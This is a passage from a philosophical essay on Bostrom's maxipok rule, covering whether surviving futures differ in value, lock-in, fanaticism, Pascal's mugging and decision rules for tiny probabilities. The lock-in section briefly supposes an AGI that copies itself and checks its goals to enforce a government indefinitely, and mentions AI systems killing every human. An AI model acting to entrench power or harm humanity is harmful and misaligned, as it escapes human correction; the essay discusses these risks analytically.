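To judge how good surviving futures would be, we need to know what people are likely to do, and some of them will be trying to do good. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't settle the question. Most of them aren't cars either, but General Motors still builds cars. There is also a physical limit on how much value we can get from a given amount of resources, if only because they can support a limited amount of computation.

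The evidence is mixed on whether the most intense happiness is far better than ordinary happiness. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. But a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand. Our perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that the same is true of some pleasures, which suggests that extreme experiences aren't so far above ordinary ones. This pattern might hold only within a single kind of experience, though. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

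MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you choose the ten years, you seem to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. But we may be unable to imagine such an experience. There was no evolutionary pressure to make us as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes and can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may be why extreme pain comes to us more easily than extreme joy. Other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

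They remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best, and find it even harder to assess on views where value depends on satisfying preferences or on things like the appreciation of beauty. But they argue that even if it were true, it wouldn't strongly support Dichotomy.

### Dividing up the future

One reason is that different groups may control different parts of the future and use them for different ends. Suppose the groups that produce valorium will control 30% of the available resources, and everyone else's share will produce almost nothing of value. If the best attainable future is worth 1, this one is worth 0.3. Removing a 1% risk of extinction adds 0.003 to expected value. Raising the valorium producers' share from 30% to 31% adds about 0.01, more than three times as much, but it doesn't drastically change humanity's potential. Individuals may also split their own resources between moral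 and selfish ends, which makes intermediate outcomes even more likely.

This objection applies to the other defences too. Even if good enough societies converge on the best one, some groups may not be good enough to do so. If value has a ceiling, a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to it, but only if no one else uses a large share to produce suffering.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that division could support Dichotomy if there were vast numbers of groups, because their differences would average out. If a million equal groups each had an independent 30% chance of producing valorium, the share that produced it would almost certainly fall within 0.2 percentage points of 30%. Surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main task would be to survive until the division. The commenter is right that futures would vary little by chance. But if we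 could raise each group's chance to 31%, the share would settle near 31% just as reliably, so the result would be predictable but we could still change it. The groups also might not be independent. If they all inherited their values from a few early societies, someone who influenced those societies could affect every group at once.

### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

The other general objection is that we don't know whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose we give some credence to the view that futures fall into two clusters of value, and some to the view that their value varies continuously. Combining the two views puts a good deal of probability between the clusters, so our overall expectations aren't dichotomous.

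MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because more may be at stake if Dichotomy is true. If we give Dichotomy only a 10% chance, but good futures are a thousand times better if it's true, more than 99% of the expected value comes from that possibility. We might then do best to act as if it were true. Assessing this requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do so. We could assume, for example, that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same on each theory, or that stubbing a toe is equally bad on each.

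MacAskill and Assadi consider several such methods and find none on which the best futures are better if value has a ceiling. They also reject the suggestion that convergence and high stakes go together because both depend on there being objective moral truths, since people could ignore objective truths as easily as any others. On the toe-stubbing method, though, the best futures are much better if Extremity of the Best is true. But the same reasoning also applies to theories on which the best uses of resources are 10, 1,000, 100,000 and so on times as good as typical ones. If each theory is only ten times less likely than the one before, each contributes ten times as much to the expected value of the best use, and the total grows without limit. They take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme theories.

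But uncertainty about Dichotomy doesn't by itself refute maxipok. Suppose a project would improve every surviving future by 5% if futures can vary continuously, and achieve nothing if Dichotomy is true. If we are 90% confident in Dichotomy, the project's expected gain is 0.5%, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is still about twice as good. The project becomes the better choice once we give Dichotomy less than an 80% chance. How much doubt about Dichotomy we can tolerate therefore depends on how large the available trajectory changes are.

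### Lock-in

Trajectory changes can compete with reducing existential risk only if they last. *Persistence scepticism* is the view that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade, so even world wars and global dictatorships make no difference in the very long run. This view seems to support maxipok whether or not Dichotomy is true.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that persistence scepticism supports a different rule, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating *civilization* survives. If nothing except survival has lasting effects, even a seemingly permanent tyranny would eventually end, so there is no special reason to prevent one. The new rule would also give no reason to work on AI alignment, they argue, because AI systems that killed every human could carry on a civilization that humans had started. A persistence sceptic would therefore have to give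 up much of what people now do for existential safety.

They also think the scepticism is mistaken. By lock-in they mean that civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or one that inevitably leads to such a state. They consider this at least as likely as extinction this century. It could happen in two main ways. The first involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Human rulers die and their successors have other ideas, but an AGI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Whoever gave it that task could fix a system of government indefinitely.

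The second way is through space settlement. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its own star system against a much stronger attacker. It could hide behind clouds of dust, for example, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first groups to claim territory might then keep it, along with their values and institutions, for as long as the stars last.

Earlier events can matter because they influence who is in charge when lock-in happens. A dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and so still be in power when AGI arrives and use it to make the regime permanent.

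A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that even AGI could keep its values fixed. It would go on learning, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals and even how it understood them. Comparing itself with a stored copy of its original version would protect it against accidental changes, but not obviously against changes that come from learning, because the original might interpret a constitution in the same new way if it met the same unforeseen situation.

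The lock-in has to last an extremely long time to matter as much as extinction. In Bostrom's conservative scenario, humanity survives for another ten million centuries. If the authoritarian control in Strong World Government lasted for ten thousand centuries, the loss would be 5% of a thousandth of the future's value, or 0.00005. That is far less than the gain of 0.01, so the world government would be well worth having. The loss outweighs the gain only if the control lasts for more than two million centuries. Extinction is permanent without any enforcement, because no one is left to reverse it.

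MacAskill and Assadi conclude that if lock-in is possible on that scale, we should try to postpone or improve it. Governments could write treaties that expire unless renewed, or temporarily ban claims on territory in space. They could also try to prevent any one country or company from controlling the institutions that govern AGI. Instead of focusing only on existential risk, MacAskill and Assadi would focus on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

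### Maxipok as a heuristic

In comments collected on the Effective Altruism Forum as *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects less to these arguments than to their target. He is the commenter who denied that a heuristic can be true or false, and he would judge maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might reasonably adopt. He distinguishes this heuristic from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should be guided by maxipok. He thinks Bostrom sometimes writes in support of the strong version, but Cotton-Barratt has argued against it.

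On this view, Strong World Government shows that maxipok sometimes fails, which its defenders never denied. To show that we should stop using it, MacAskill and Assadi would need to offer a rule that does better. Cotton-Barratt complains that they recommend other projects without arguing that pursuing them would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

This is a serious complaint, because trajectory changes are hard to predict. Suppose a project will change the value of the future by 5%, with a 55% chance of making it better and a 45% chance of making it worse. The expected gain is 0.05 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.005, half the gain from reliably reducing existential risk by one percentage point. But efforts to reduce existential risk may not be reliable either. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* points out that we don't know whether to slow AI down or to press on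 in the hope of making it safe before someone less careful builds it. Beckstead had similar doubts about both kinds of project in 2013. He thought that no one could have foreseen the lasting influence of the life of Jesus, and that we often can't tell whether research on a specific risk is making progress. He therefore wanted people to take broader efforts more seriously, such as improving education and political institutions, which might do good in many unforeseeable ways. Bostrom replied that maxipok doesn't favour direct methods over indirect ones, so its followers could support such efforts too, provided they made an OK outcome more likely.

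Cotton-Barratt also thinks that a weaker claim than Dichotomy is enough to support maxipok. He finds it plausible that *most* lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't. Another commenter similarly thinks that the future will be worth little unless people reflect thoroughly before deciding how to use its resources.

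To see how much this weaker claim could support, suppose there is a 20% chance of a harmful lock-in, which would have a 90% chance of destroying 95% of the future's value and a 10% chance of destroying half. The expected loss is 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.181, and only 0.01 of this comes from the milder lock-ins. Someone who followed maxipok and counted only the severe lock-ins as catastrophes would therefore be working on about 94% of the expected loss. This seems good enough for a rule of thumb, but maxipok would give a donor no reason to fund an unusually cheap way to prevent the milder lock-ins, even though they should.

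Another commenter defends maxipok as something that rivals can agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. This advantage is real for extinction but smaller for existential catastrophe in general, because governments that disagree about which values are good will also disagree about which futures are dismally flawed. And some of the proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* don't require agreement about values. Governments that fear each other's visions of the future could all have reason to sign a treaty that expires, or to leave the stars unclaimed for now.

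## Whether the rule demands fanatical gambles

The case for preventing extinction, or for stopping bad institutions from becoming permanent, comes mostly from multiplying a small probability by an enormous value. Such reasoning may commit us to fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2022) defines in *In Defense of Fanaticism* by comparing two options. The safe option gives a value *v* for certain. The risky one gives a value *V* with probability ε and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism is the view that for every ε above zero and every finite *v*, some finite *V* is large enough to make the risky option better.

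We can't tell from a single gamble whether someone is a fanatic, because a fanatic may require a larger prize when the odds are longer. A person who gives up a certain benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a particular prize might refuse the same prize at one in a quadrillion, and might refuse every prize at some still smaller probability. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds the matching claim that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. This is closer to the choices maxipok is about, where we accept a certain loss now to make a disaster slightly less likely.

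### Testing the rules

The lexical rule accepts any sacrifice for any cut in existential risk, unless the sacrifice itself raises the risk. Unlike fanaticism, it doesn't require a larger prize to make up for worse odds.

But the lexical rule is quite moderate when both options reduce existential risk. It ranks a certain cut of one percentage point above a one-in-a-billion chance of removing all existential risk, because the second option lowers the risk by at most a billionth. Literal maxipok is moderate in the same way. The probability of an OK outcome can't exceed 1, so a larger payoff can't make a long shot more attractive. Literal maxipok would even reject a future a trillion times larger if it came with an extra one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe.

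The expected-value rule behaves the other way round. If the value at stake is fixed and finite, the rule refuses any chance below the break-even reduction. But if value has no upper limit, the rule implies fanaticism, because for any *v* and ε we can choose a *V* larger than *v*/ε. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out, expected value theory has this implication exactly when value is unbounded. (They call the view "recklessness".)

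This matters in practice even though the actual future has some definite size, because we don't know that size and have to average over the possibilities. Besides his estimates of 10¹⁶ and 10⁵² lives, Bostrom mentions in a note that a civilization which saved all its mass and energy until the universe had cooled could perform up to 10¹²¹ computations. On his assumption that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, that is enough for about 10⁹⁴ hundred-year lives. The table shows what happens when someone who was certain of 10¹⁶ lives gives a minute credence to each of the larger numbers.

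| Credences | Expected number of lives | Smallest cut in risk worth a million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ lives for certain | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| and a credence of 10⁻²⁰ in 10⁵² lives | 10³² | 10⁻²⁶ |
| and a credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ in 10⁹⁴ lives | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁻³⁸ |

There is no obvious limit to how large a future we should consider. Known physics may set one, but we can't be completely certain that known physics is right. Suppose there is an endless series of possible futures, each a thousand times larger than the one before and only ten times less likely. Each then adds a hundred times as much expected value as the one before, so the total is infinite, and any reduction in risk, however small, is worth any finite sacrifice. If each future were instead ten thousand times less likely than the one before, all the later futures together would add only about 11% to the expected value of the first. Whether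 the expected-value rule is fanatical in practice therefore depends on how quickly our credence falls as the futures get larger, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion about that.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself wrote the best-known illustration of the problem. In the short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and finds that he has forgotten his gun. He instead offers to bring back ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of being honest, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that this promise is much less credible, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

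The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal as many extra days of happy life as he likes. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100. Pascal doesn't discount the future, isn't averse to risk, and thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

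Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite. This makes the case harder to dismiss than Pascal's wager, the historical Pascal's argument for believing in God because of the infinite reward. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts an earlier version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem. In his version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to existential risk.

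Suppose the mugger threatens to end humanity unless he gets $10, and we again put the chance that he can and will do it at 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who follows literal maxipok should pay only if $10 couldn't reduce existential risk more elsewhere. On Todd's estimate ($100 billion for one percentage point), spending $10 on existential safety lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², ten thousand times as much as paying the mugger would, so they should spend it on that instead. On Tarsney's more cautious estimate, $10 lowers the risk by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so they should pay the mugger. Threatening more people doesn't help the mugger, because every existential catastrophe counts the same under literal maxipok. Someone who maximizes expected value lacks this protection, since the mugger can always name a larger number.

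A more recent dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tries to persuade Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. If the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that the pint prevents extinction is worth ten billion lives. The pint might also cause extinction, but as with the indirect effects of saving a billion people, a slight difference between the two chances is enough to decide whether to buy it.

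Wilkinson reads Bostrom's dialogue as a reductio of the reasoning that leads Pascal to pay. But the argument for maxipok that Bostrom published four years later uses the same kind of multiplication, and his note on extremely small chances does not resolve the problem.

### The risk, the programme and the donor

People who work on existential risk often reply that they aren't being mugged, because the danger isn't improbable. This is a common defence of work on AI in particular. To assess it, we need to distinguish three probabilities:

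- *The risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens.
- *The programme's effect* is the amount by which everyone's work on the problem, taken together, lowers that probability.
- *The donor's effect* is the probability that one person's contribution makes the difference between catastrophe and survival.

Most published estimates of the risk aren't tiny. Bostrom cites an informal 2008 poll of mainly academic experts on global catastrophes, whose median probability of human extinction before the end of the century was 19%. He warns that the respondents may not represent experts in general. Coleman and colleagues report a lower median of 6% among specialists, but that is still more than a hundred trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger. Both figures cover extinction from every cause. If AI accounted for only a tenth of that 6%, the risk of extinction from AI would be 0.6%, or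 about one in 170. This excludes catastrophes that people survive.

Even if the risk is high, one donor's effect on it can be tiny, so the donor may still be taking a Pascalian gamble. Todd estimates that a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. That might happen if the money had a 1-in-10,000 chance of determining whether a laboratory opened, and the laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. On Tarsney's estimate, the same donation lowers the risk by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below the chance that Pascal gives the mugger.

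Defenders reply that the same is true of voting. The EA Forum's entry says the case for working on these causes isn't fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of a hundred million citizens $1,000 better off. The expected benefit of the vote is $10,000, and nobody thinks a person who votes for this reason has been tricked. The chance that one vote matters is small because the work is divided among so many people. If all the candidate's supporters vote, she will probably win, whereas Pascal's mugger almost certainly couldn't perform the magic he promises even if everyone in the world gave him their wallets.

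This suggests that we should look at the programme's effect. If a hundred million people each gave $1,000, and Todd is right about what the money buys, they would lower the risk by a full percentage point. Each donor would be in roughly the position of a voter. But if all the work that humanity could do on a problem would lower the risk by only one in a trillion, the comparison with voting fails, even if the catastrophe itself is quite likely. An asteroid that was certain to hit us and that we had almost no hope of deflecting would be a case of this kind. So the defence of AI safety as an ordinary good cause depends on how much difference the whole field can make, and on this the estimates we have seen are far apart. (Tarsney's low figure for each donor comes mostly from dividing the effect among everyone who will work in the next thousand years.)

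Voters also know which candidate their vote will count for, whereas a donor to AI safety may not know whether the research will slow down dangerous systems or help someone build them. There are also many elections, so people who vote for good reasons will decide some close ones over the years and across many countries, and their gambles will do good overall. The hundred million donors are all trying to affect a single outcome, whether humanity survives. If every one of them gives, they improve the odds by one percentage point, which is a great deal when the stakes are so high, but there is still a 99% chance that their money makes no difference.

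### A trilemma

We can't avoid fanaticism entirely without giving up something else that seems obvious, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. Any theory must be *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. On a reckless theory, the final ticket is worth taking. On a timid theory, some trade along the way is not worth making, so a slight loss of probability sometimes outweighs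 any increase in the payoff, however large. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

Suppose that humanity is in the dying person's place, that an OK future is certain, and that the devil offers one ten times as large with a 0.1% chance of extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks that ten times as many lives are ten times as good accepts this trade and 49,999 more like it, and humanity almost certainly dies out. Someone who follows maxipok literally refuses the first trade. Maxipok is therefore timid about the size of the future, although the usual argument for it is an expected-value argument that leads to recklessness. Each of the following answers to the problem of small chances is either a choice about where to stop in this series, if anywhere, or an attempt to show that we will rarely face one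 like it.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest answer is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended it, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Monton's reason is that we only live once. People often justify maximizing expected value by its results in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason in choices about your own life, but how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and with enough decisions even very long shots will sometimes succeed. This reply is weaker for existential risk, because the gambles are all on one future.

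Whether a threshold of one in a billion undermines maxipok depends on which probability we compare with it. If we use the donor's effect, someone who has $1,000 to give and accepts Todd's estimate can ignore the whole problem, since 10⁻¹⁰ is below the threshold. But a hundred million such donors could each do the same, even though together they could lower the risk by a percentage point. If we use the risk or the programme's effect, the threshold excludes very little of the work that people actually do. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, who examines the issue in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), says in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that people who discount small probabilities to zero should still be longtermists.

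The simple version has a serious flaw, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. "Ten more years of happy life" might have a probability of one half, but every exact way of spending those ten years has a probability far below any threshold. If we described the outcomes in enough detail, we would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore propose a better version, which they call *tail discounting*. We arrange an action's possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off the worst billionth and the best billionth of the probability, and rank actions by the expected value of what remains. We use the parts we cut off only to break ties.

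This version treats existential risk and the mugger differently. If the risk of catastrophe is 6%, cutting off the worst billionth leaves nearly all of that 6% in place. A donation that lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ then counts almost in full, because it slightly reduces the probability of a catastrophe that is likely enough to survive the cut. The part we cut off includes the mugger's magic, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and a future of 10⁵² lives in which we have a credence of 10⁻²⁰. Tail discounting therefore supports the reply that AI risk differs from a mugging because the risk is high, but it also stops improbable giant futures from dominating the calculation. Maxipok would keep a large but limited priority, based on the futures we think reasonably likely.

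The problem with tail discounting is that it gives us no reason, except to break ties, to reduce existential risk further once that risk is below one in a billion. It would also allow us to raise the risk from zero to 0.9 in a billion to give one person an extra minute of happiness. If people took ten million such gambles, judging each separately, the total risk of catastrophe would be about 0.9%.

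Someone with a threshold can also want to prevent a choice they would later make. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that tomorrow you will have to choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If the choice comes up, you will take the gamble, because its chance of success will be well above your threshold of one in a billion. But today the overall chance that the gamble succeeds is one in ten billion, which you ignore, so you would rather commit yourself to saving the life. You might even pay someone to stop you from changing your mind, although all you will learn tomorrow is that the choice has come up.

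### Bounded value

If value has a ceiling, the mugger can't keep offering more valuable prizes, so for any certain good, some probabilities are too small for any prize to justify giving it up. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't have this effect. For example, in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a cautious person might treat a 1% chance of a prize as if it were a 0.01% chance. But a prize a hundred times larger would make up for this, and Beckstead and Thomas show that the theory remains reckless unless value also has a ceiling.

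If the value of the future has a ceiling, maxipok becomes an ordinary expected-value priority that we could in principle calculate. Suppose the best possible future is worth at most a thousand times the lives of the eight billion people alive now. The loss from extinction is then equivalent to at most eight trillion lives, so a cut in risk must be at least 1.25 in ten million to justify the loss of a million lives. A serious international programme might achieve that. A single donor wouldn't, but wouldn't have to give up a million lives either. The ranking of small donations still depends on what they cost and what they achieve.

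We saw in connection with surviving futures that a ceiling makes the value of our actions depend on how many happy aliens there are. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a version of this problem. Suppose that *n* people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability *p*, whatever we do. We can choose between two actions:

- *Action B* creates *n* people here with a tiny probability *q*, in a case where the distant people don't exist.
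- *Action C* creates *N* people here with probability *p*, in exactly the case where the distant people do exist.

If *N* is a trillion times *n*, and *p* is a trillion times *q*, then action C creates a trillion times as many people as action B, with a trillion times the probability, so it seems far better. But in the universe as a whole, B gives a probability of *p* + *q* that *n* people exist, while C gives a slightly lower probability, *p*, that *n* + *N* people exist. On a timid theory, in some cases of this form, no increase in the number of people can make up for the slight loss of probability, so C is no better than B.

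A timid theory also cannot avoid trouble by being timid only about near-certain and very valuable things. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that saves 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket, which has a 10% chance. We can improve the mechanism so that it saves 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. This seems a clear improvement. We can then raise the number to 100,000, with 998 saved if it malfunctions, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves a vast number of people with probability 9.9% and otherwise no one. If a transitive timid theory implies that this is no better than the original raffle, it must deny that at least one of the steps is an improvement, although each step saves ten times as many people if the mechanism works and at most one fewer if it malfunctions.

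### Sceptical priors

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal at first sensibly finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100. His mistake, on this view, is to later assign a single probability to the mugger keeping *any* promise, before hearing what the promise is. If his credence had fallen at least as fast as the number of promised happy days rose, the mugger could have gained nothing by raising his offer.

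Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and Yudkowsky have both explored versions of this idea. Karnofsky's concerns rough estimates of how much good a charity does. Suppose experience suggests that charities of some type do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and a new estimate says that one of them does *X* units, give or take *X*. If both uncertainties follow normal distributions, we should weight each figure by the inverse square of its uncertainty, which gives a combined estimate of

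(1 + 1/*X*) / (1 + 1/*X*²).

If the new estimate is 10, the combined estimate is about 1.09. If it is 1,000, the combined estimate is only 1.001. A larger estimate therefore raises the combined estimate less, provided that its uncertainty grows in proportion. The argument for existential safety relies on estimates that are both very large and very uncertain, so it seems that we should mostly ignore them.

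The version that Yudkowsky considered is about our place in the world. If a few people control the fate of an enormous number, most people are not among those few. Before looking at the evidence, we should therefore think it unlikely that we are. Suppose 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives, and the eight billion of us alive now are in a position to decide whether it does. The prior probability that we are the deciding generation is then about one in 1.25 million. Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by that probability gives eight billion, the number of people already alive, so the penalty cancels the future's whole contribution to the stakes.

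But evidence can overcome prior odds of a million to one, and Bostrom's conservative scenario, unlike a stranger's promise, has evidence behind it. Geological and astronomical evidence suggests that the Earth will stay habitable for a very long time, and the existence of nuclear weapons suggests that our generation could do irreparable damage. The penalty is much larger for 10⁵² future lives, where the odds against our being so important are about 10⁴² to one. Yet if every telescope showed a vast, empty universe that our descendants could reach, someone who applied the penalty strictly would have to draw the odd conclusion that the telescopes were faulty, because otherwise we would matter too much.

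Sceptical priors also leave the theoretical question open, because they affect which probability we assign, and fanaticism is a claim about what to do once we have assigned it. If a careful sceptic had a credence of 10⁻³⁰ that an action would secure 10⁵⁰ lives, the expected-value rule would still require them to sacrifice a billion people for it.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney finds it counterintuitive that we should have to make such a sacrifice at odds of 10⁻³⁰, but he doesn't think making it would be irrational. He wants a theory on which such long shots are optional. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), he bases one on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Tarsney's rule forbids choosing a dominated option and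 permits everything else.

This sounds too weak to be useful. It doesn't even require us to prefer a 99% chance of saving a million people to saving one person for certain, because the certain option gives a better chance of saving at least one. But Tarsney points out that if we care about the total value in the world, our uncertainty about the value that doesn't depend on us also matters. He compares our position to that of a young person choosing a pension fund, who cares about her total wealth at 65 and doesn't know what her other assets will be worth by then.

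Suppose that we can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. We are so unsure how many good lives the universe contains that neighbouring totals are almost equally likely, each with a probability of about *q*. Now pick any target for the total. Saving one life makes the difference between missing the target and reaching it only if the universe would otherwise fall short by exactly one, which has a probability of *q*. The gamble makes the difference if the universe would fall short by up to 1,000 and the gamble also succeeds, which has a probability of 1,000*q* × 1%, or 10*q*. The gamble therefore gives a better chance of reaching the target, whichever one we pick, and Tarsney's rule requires us to take it. (The argument works for every target only if *q* changes slowly enough, even for very high and very low totals.)

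Beyond some point, a larger prize doesn't help the gamble, because the gamble can't raise the chance of reaching a target by more than its own chance of success. Suppose *q* is 10⁻¹² for the likeliest totals, and the safe option saves 1,000 lives. The safe option then adds 10⁻⁹ to the chance of reaching some target. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of success can't add that much, even if the prize is 10⁵² lives, so it doesn't dominate the safe option. The safe option doesn't dominate the gamble either, so we may choose either one.

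Wilkinson gives a condition that we can apply to maxipok if the background value follows one family of distributions, shaped like a bell but with more probability far from the middle. Suppose there is an even chance that the background value lies within a distance *s* of the middle. Then a gamble with a chance ε of a large enough prize dominates a certain gain of *v* whenever *s* is at least *v*/ε. Spending $1,000 on vitamin A saves about a third of a life. Spending it on existential safety instead dominates if *s* is at least about three billion lives on Todd's estimate of what the money would do, or about 17 quadrillion on Tarsney's. Whether we are that uncertain depends a good deal on how many inhabited planets we think there may be. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney's reasoning favours gambles with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower. Tarsney's rule would then require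 us to support large safety programmes, but leave us free to decline Bostrom's most extreme gambles.

The problem is that our duties then depend on our ignorance about things we can't affect. Wilkinson argues this in what he calls the Indology objection. In his example, all your uncertainty about the background concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilization, and you have to take a long shot because you don't know how well its inhabitants lived. You could find out through years of research, but you already know that whatever you found, the long shot would no longer be better than the safe option. It seems irrational to insist on the gamble when you know that learning the truth would remove the reason for it.

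### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism, though he admits that it's very counterintuitive. His main example is a choice between giving $2,000 for bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, and giving it to speculative research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The research might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if the bednets saved a billion people.

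But he thinks we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1% as zero will presumably also treat 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as zero, whether or not they should. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't show that it is wrong. Most people who reject fanaticism on reflection know that 1% isn't zero.

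His positive arguments don't assume that we should maximize expected value. One of them relies on the principle that if we multiply all the values in two gambles by the same number, our ranking of them shouldn't change. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. There are two possibilities:

- *Some prize at those odds is better than saving one person.* If we multiply everything by 1,000, a prize 1,000 times larger should be better than saving 1,000 people, which contradicts what we supposed.
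- *No prize at those odds is better than any certain benefit, however trivial.* Then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Someone who denies fanaticism must therefore either reject the principle or accept that a minute difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value. Rejecting the principle is easier for those who believe in a ceiling on value than for those who think each additional life is worth as much as the last. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion. He argues that we can't fully satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions if we also accept a weak dominance principle, that betterness is never circular, and that any outcome could be made better or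 worse. But he adds that a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs considerably more contentious premises.

Fanaticism causes problems even in cases that don't involve small probabilities of a single prize. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and saves two people if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight if it happens on the third, and so on. The expected number of people saved is infinite, so the expected-value rule ranks the game above saving any finite number for certain. But the game always ends with a finite number saved, so whatever the result, a person who follows the rule would prefer to cancel it and play again. Beckstead and Thomas argue that similar problems affect reckless theories in general, including those that don't use expected value.

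Accepting fanaticism would not necessarily vindicate maxipok, even though it removes any lower limit on the cuts in risk that are worth a sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite one. Preventing an existential catastrophe would then matter mainly because it keeps infinite value possible. It might well be a good way to do that, since an extinct civilization could not make discoveries such as how to compute with positronium. But if some other project raised the probability of infinite value by more, a consistent fanatic would have to prefer it, even if it made a finite but magnificent future less likely. Literal maxipok would forbid that project if it raised the probability of existential catastrophe at all.

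## Limits on what may be sacrificed

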